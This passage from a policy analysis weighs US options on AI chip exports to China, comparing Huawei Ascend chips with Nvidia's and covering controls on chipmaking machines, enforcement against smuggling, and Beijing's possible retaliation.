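One policy would let Nvidia sell stronger chips to China as Huawei's improve. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips. Jensen Huang made a similar case while he ran Nvidia. A Chinese laboratory that can buy a somewhat better Nvidia chip has less reason to spend months rewriting its programs for Huawei's CANN software.

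A cautious version would permit chips only up to the level that Huawei already offers. The 960DT seems to raise that level to the H100's, but that depends on what counts as "offering" a chip. The table gives each chip's total processing performance, calculated from its peak speed. The B30A, which Nvidia reportedly designed for China, is a version of the B300 with about half its computing power.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth | Position in December 2026 |
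|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4 TB/s | reaching its first customers |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3.2 TB/s | in volume production, but sold out |
| Ascend 960DT | 16,000 | 9.6 TB/s | due in Q1 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | 32,000 | not confirmed | due in Q3 2027 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | eligible for a licence |
| Nvidia B30A | about 27,000 | about 4 TB/s | above the January limit |
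| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8 TB/s | above both January limits |

If only chips available in volume count, Huawei's best is the 910C, and the H200 is already about 25 percent too powerful to sell. If the 960DT counts as soon as it is "ready", the H200 falls just within the limit. If announced chips count, the limit is set by the 960PR, which Huawei has promised for the second half of 2027, and Nvidia could sell the B30A now. Huawei could then loosen American controls just by publishing an ambitious roadmap.

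The choice of measure also matters, because the 960DT has more memory bandwidth than even the B300. If Nvidia had designed the 960DT, the chip's memory bandwidth would be too high for case-by-case review under the January rule.

Part 768 of the US Export Administration Regulations already sets a stricter test for this kind of decision. It lets the government relax certain controls if a comparable foreign product is "available-in-fact" in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. A chip that has only been announced would not pass, and even the 910C might fail because Huawei can't make enough. Because Chinese laboratories can only train models on chips they can buy, actual availability is a better basis for policy than the roadmap.

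Critics object that the sales would strengthen Chinese AI. When Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called the policy a "massive own goal", according to the German broadcaster DW. He pointed out that the H200 was far more powerful than the H20, the best chip the US had allowed until then.

The chip shortage strengthens this objection. Huawei can sell every Ascend it makes, so an H200 sold to a Chinese laboratory mostly adds to China's computing power instead of replacing an Ascend. About 880,000 H200s would equal Huawei's expected output for 2026. Supporters can reply that laboratories are choosing their software now and may be hard to win back once Huawei has enough chips. But the benefit of keeping them on Nvidia's software is years away and uncertain, while the extra computing power would be useful immediately.

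The policy also depends on Beijing, which has blocked many of the chips that Washington licensed. If Nvidia may sell only chips that match Huawei's, it will be offering China the chips that Beijing has most reason to keep out.

### Tightening the controls on memory and machines

Supporters of tighter controls focus on Huawei's suppliers. In October 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China reported that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of machines from five leading foreign suppliers in 2024. It recommended broader bans covering sales to all of China, because a ban on selected companies lets other Chinese companies buy the same machines.

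Huawei plans to get more from SMIC's older processes by stacking chips in layers, and Epoch AI has surveyed the machines this requires. The table shows the main steps from its survey, with the suppliers' home countries added.

| Step | Main suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical holes for connections between layers | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
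| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | Disco and Accretech (Japan) | Limited restrictions |
| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Bonding tested dies onto a wafer | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials (US) | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA and Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | No |

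The uncontrolled machines are enough for the two-layer chips Huawei is starting with. Epoch notes that the controlled ones matter more for improving yields and adding a third layer, which Huawei will need to reach its density target for 2031.

New controls on the bonding machines would have little effect on Ascend before 2030, when Huawei plans its first folded AI chip. Memory makers already use etching, filling and grinding machines to produce HBM, so restricting those could slow CXMT within a few years. Since memory is Huawei's tightest constraint, these restrictions would probably reduce Ascend production more this decade than controls on bonding machines would.

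Washington can't do this effectively alone. It restricts Lam's etching machines, but a Chinese factory can turn to Tokyo Electron for similar ones. Likewise, an American ban on the type of machine Besi makes would stop Applied Materials from selling it, but not Besi. The US government can claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, as it does with chips. But when it extended this power to chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own licensing systems. The MATCH Act is meant to push such countries to adopt the same limits.

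Allied governments have reasons to hesitate, because their companies would lose sales and China can retaliate against them directly. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. European carmakers warned within weeks that they might have to stop production.

The main weakness of new machine controls, even if allies agree to them, is that China may no longer need the foreign machines by the time the controls take effect. Chinese companies can stock up while governments negotiate, as they did with lithography machines. According to Epoch, Besi's orders reached a record €250 million in the last quarter of 2025, and its orders for hybrid bonders, the machines used in stacking, more than doubled in early 2026. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in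 March 2026. Nobody outside Naura knows how well it works on large AI chips, so foreign machines may still be worth controlling. But the case for controls is strongest for machines that China can neither stockpile nor copy soon, and EUV lithography machines are still the best example.

Washington could tighten the memory controls without new rules on chipmaking machines. The Commerce Department could restrict finished chip packages by the amount and speed of their memory, as well as by their processor, to stop smugglers from moving HBM in packages with weak processors. Makers of legitimate products that also use HBM, such as network processors, would face more paperwork.

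### Enforcing the existing rules

People who disagree about which sales Washington should allow still support stricter enforcement, because even a generous licensing policy fails if buyers can ignore it. Enforcement has also advanced more than the other options since Huawei's announcement. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang.

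The scandal centres on the Singapore company Megaspeed. The Information reported that Jensen Huang's long-standing ties to Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed, enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that the remote access rule could help the department answer its critics. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are now asking for records of the investigation.

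The Chip Security Act would help officials find chips after they leave the factory. In one common design, a server at a known location sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves less, because a congested network could also cause the delay.

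Location checks could make it harder to smuggle Nvidia chips, but they wouldn't work on the parts that go into Ascend, because memory stacks and unfinished wafers can't respond to a server that verifies location. The checks also conflict with the policy of selling more chips to China, since Beijing summoned Nvidia in 2025 over fears that its chips contained this kind of feature.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business of which they own at least 50 percent. Huawei could then no longer avoid the Entity List by using an unlisted subsidiary as a front to place orders. But the department suspended the rule as part of the trade truce. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, so the rule would return then unless the department extended the suspension along with the truce.

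Even when in force, an ownership rule misses companies that act for Huawei but don't belong to it. Sophgo, which obtained TSMC wafers for Huawei, presented itself as an independent chip designer. The November rule's stricter checks at chip factories are more useful against this tactic because they apply to any designer that lacks approval. They might also catch some of the weak processors that smugglers use to carry HBM. But the checks only cover chips made on fairly advanced processes, so smugglers could avoid them by having the processors made on an older one.

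A practical objection to relying on enforcement is that smugglers can adapt faster than the government. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $191 million, and the Financial Times found that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. The bureau can investigate only some smuggling cases, and a new front company costs little to set up. Large data centres are easier to find than couriers carrying memory stacks in their luggage, so enforcement will probably reduce renting more than it reduces Huawei's supply of smuggled memory.

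### Discouraging Ascend use abroad

The fourth policy targets Huawei's customers outside China. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department published guidance on the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which bars people from buying, selling, financing or using a product they know was supplied in violation of export controls. The department said Huawei had probably designed or made these chips in violation of the controls, so anyone who used them without permission risked prosecution, fines or the loss of export rights. It made an exception for companies that only wanted to test a chip's capabilities.

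The department first said in a press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but it soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using Chinese AI chips. The warning fits the legal rule better because a violation depends on what the user knows. China's commerce ministry still accused Washington of undermining the trade talks that the two countries had just held in Geneva. It warned that anyone who helped enforce the guidance could be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions.

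A week after the guidance appeared, Malaysia withdrew its announcement about deploying 3,000 Ascend chips. The Malaysian government didn't blame the guidance, but the timing suggests the threat can deter a cautious buyer. The department named only 910-series chips, which were Huawei's newest at the time. It could apply the same reasoning to the 950 and 960 if SMIC makes them with American machines and without a licence.

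Under the guidance, foreign companies may have to break one government's law to obey the other. The guidance is also hard to enforce against a customer that rents Ascend chips in a Chinese data centre over the internet. The problem it addresses is small for now, because Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

Washington could instead try to make American chips the easier choice. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the government to promote exports of complete American AI systems, including chips, models and software. The November rule works against this by adding paperwork for Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The May 2025 guidance also discourages those countries from buying Huawei chips.

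### How China could respond

Beijing has already used purchase limits, customs pressure and an antitrust case against American chip companies. The 960DT would make purchase limits less harmful to China by giving its laboratories a domestic chip about as fast as the H200. As long as Huawei can't meet demand, though, each blocked H200 still leaves a Chinese company with less computing power.

Rare earths give China more influence over other countries because it refines most of the world's supply, and the metals go into the magnets and precision parts of many machines, including chipmaking equipment. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the United States announced its 50 percent ownership rule, Beijing announced export controls that would also cover foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Washington similarly claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.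 Beijing planned to review applications case by case when the rare earths were for advanced chips.

Washington then suspended the ownership rule in exchange for Beijing suspending its October controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) also lists a Chinese commitment to end retaliation against American chipmakers. The exchange shows that a new American rule can hurt the United States beyond lost chip sales, and that Washington is willing to suspend an enforcement measure for access to minerals.

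In September 2026 US officials said that China's rare-earth shipments were falling short of what Washington expected, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The US is also straining the truce with its November rule on renting, which could take away much of the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, five weeks before existing data centres must have their licences. Huawei has promised the 960DT for the same quarter.
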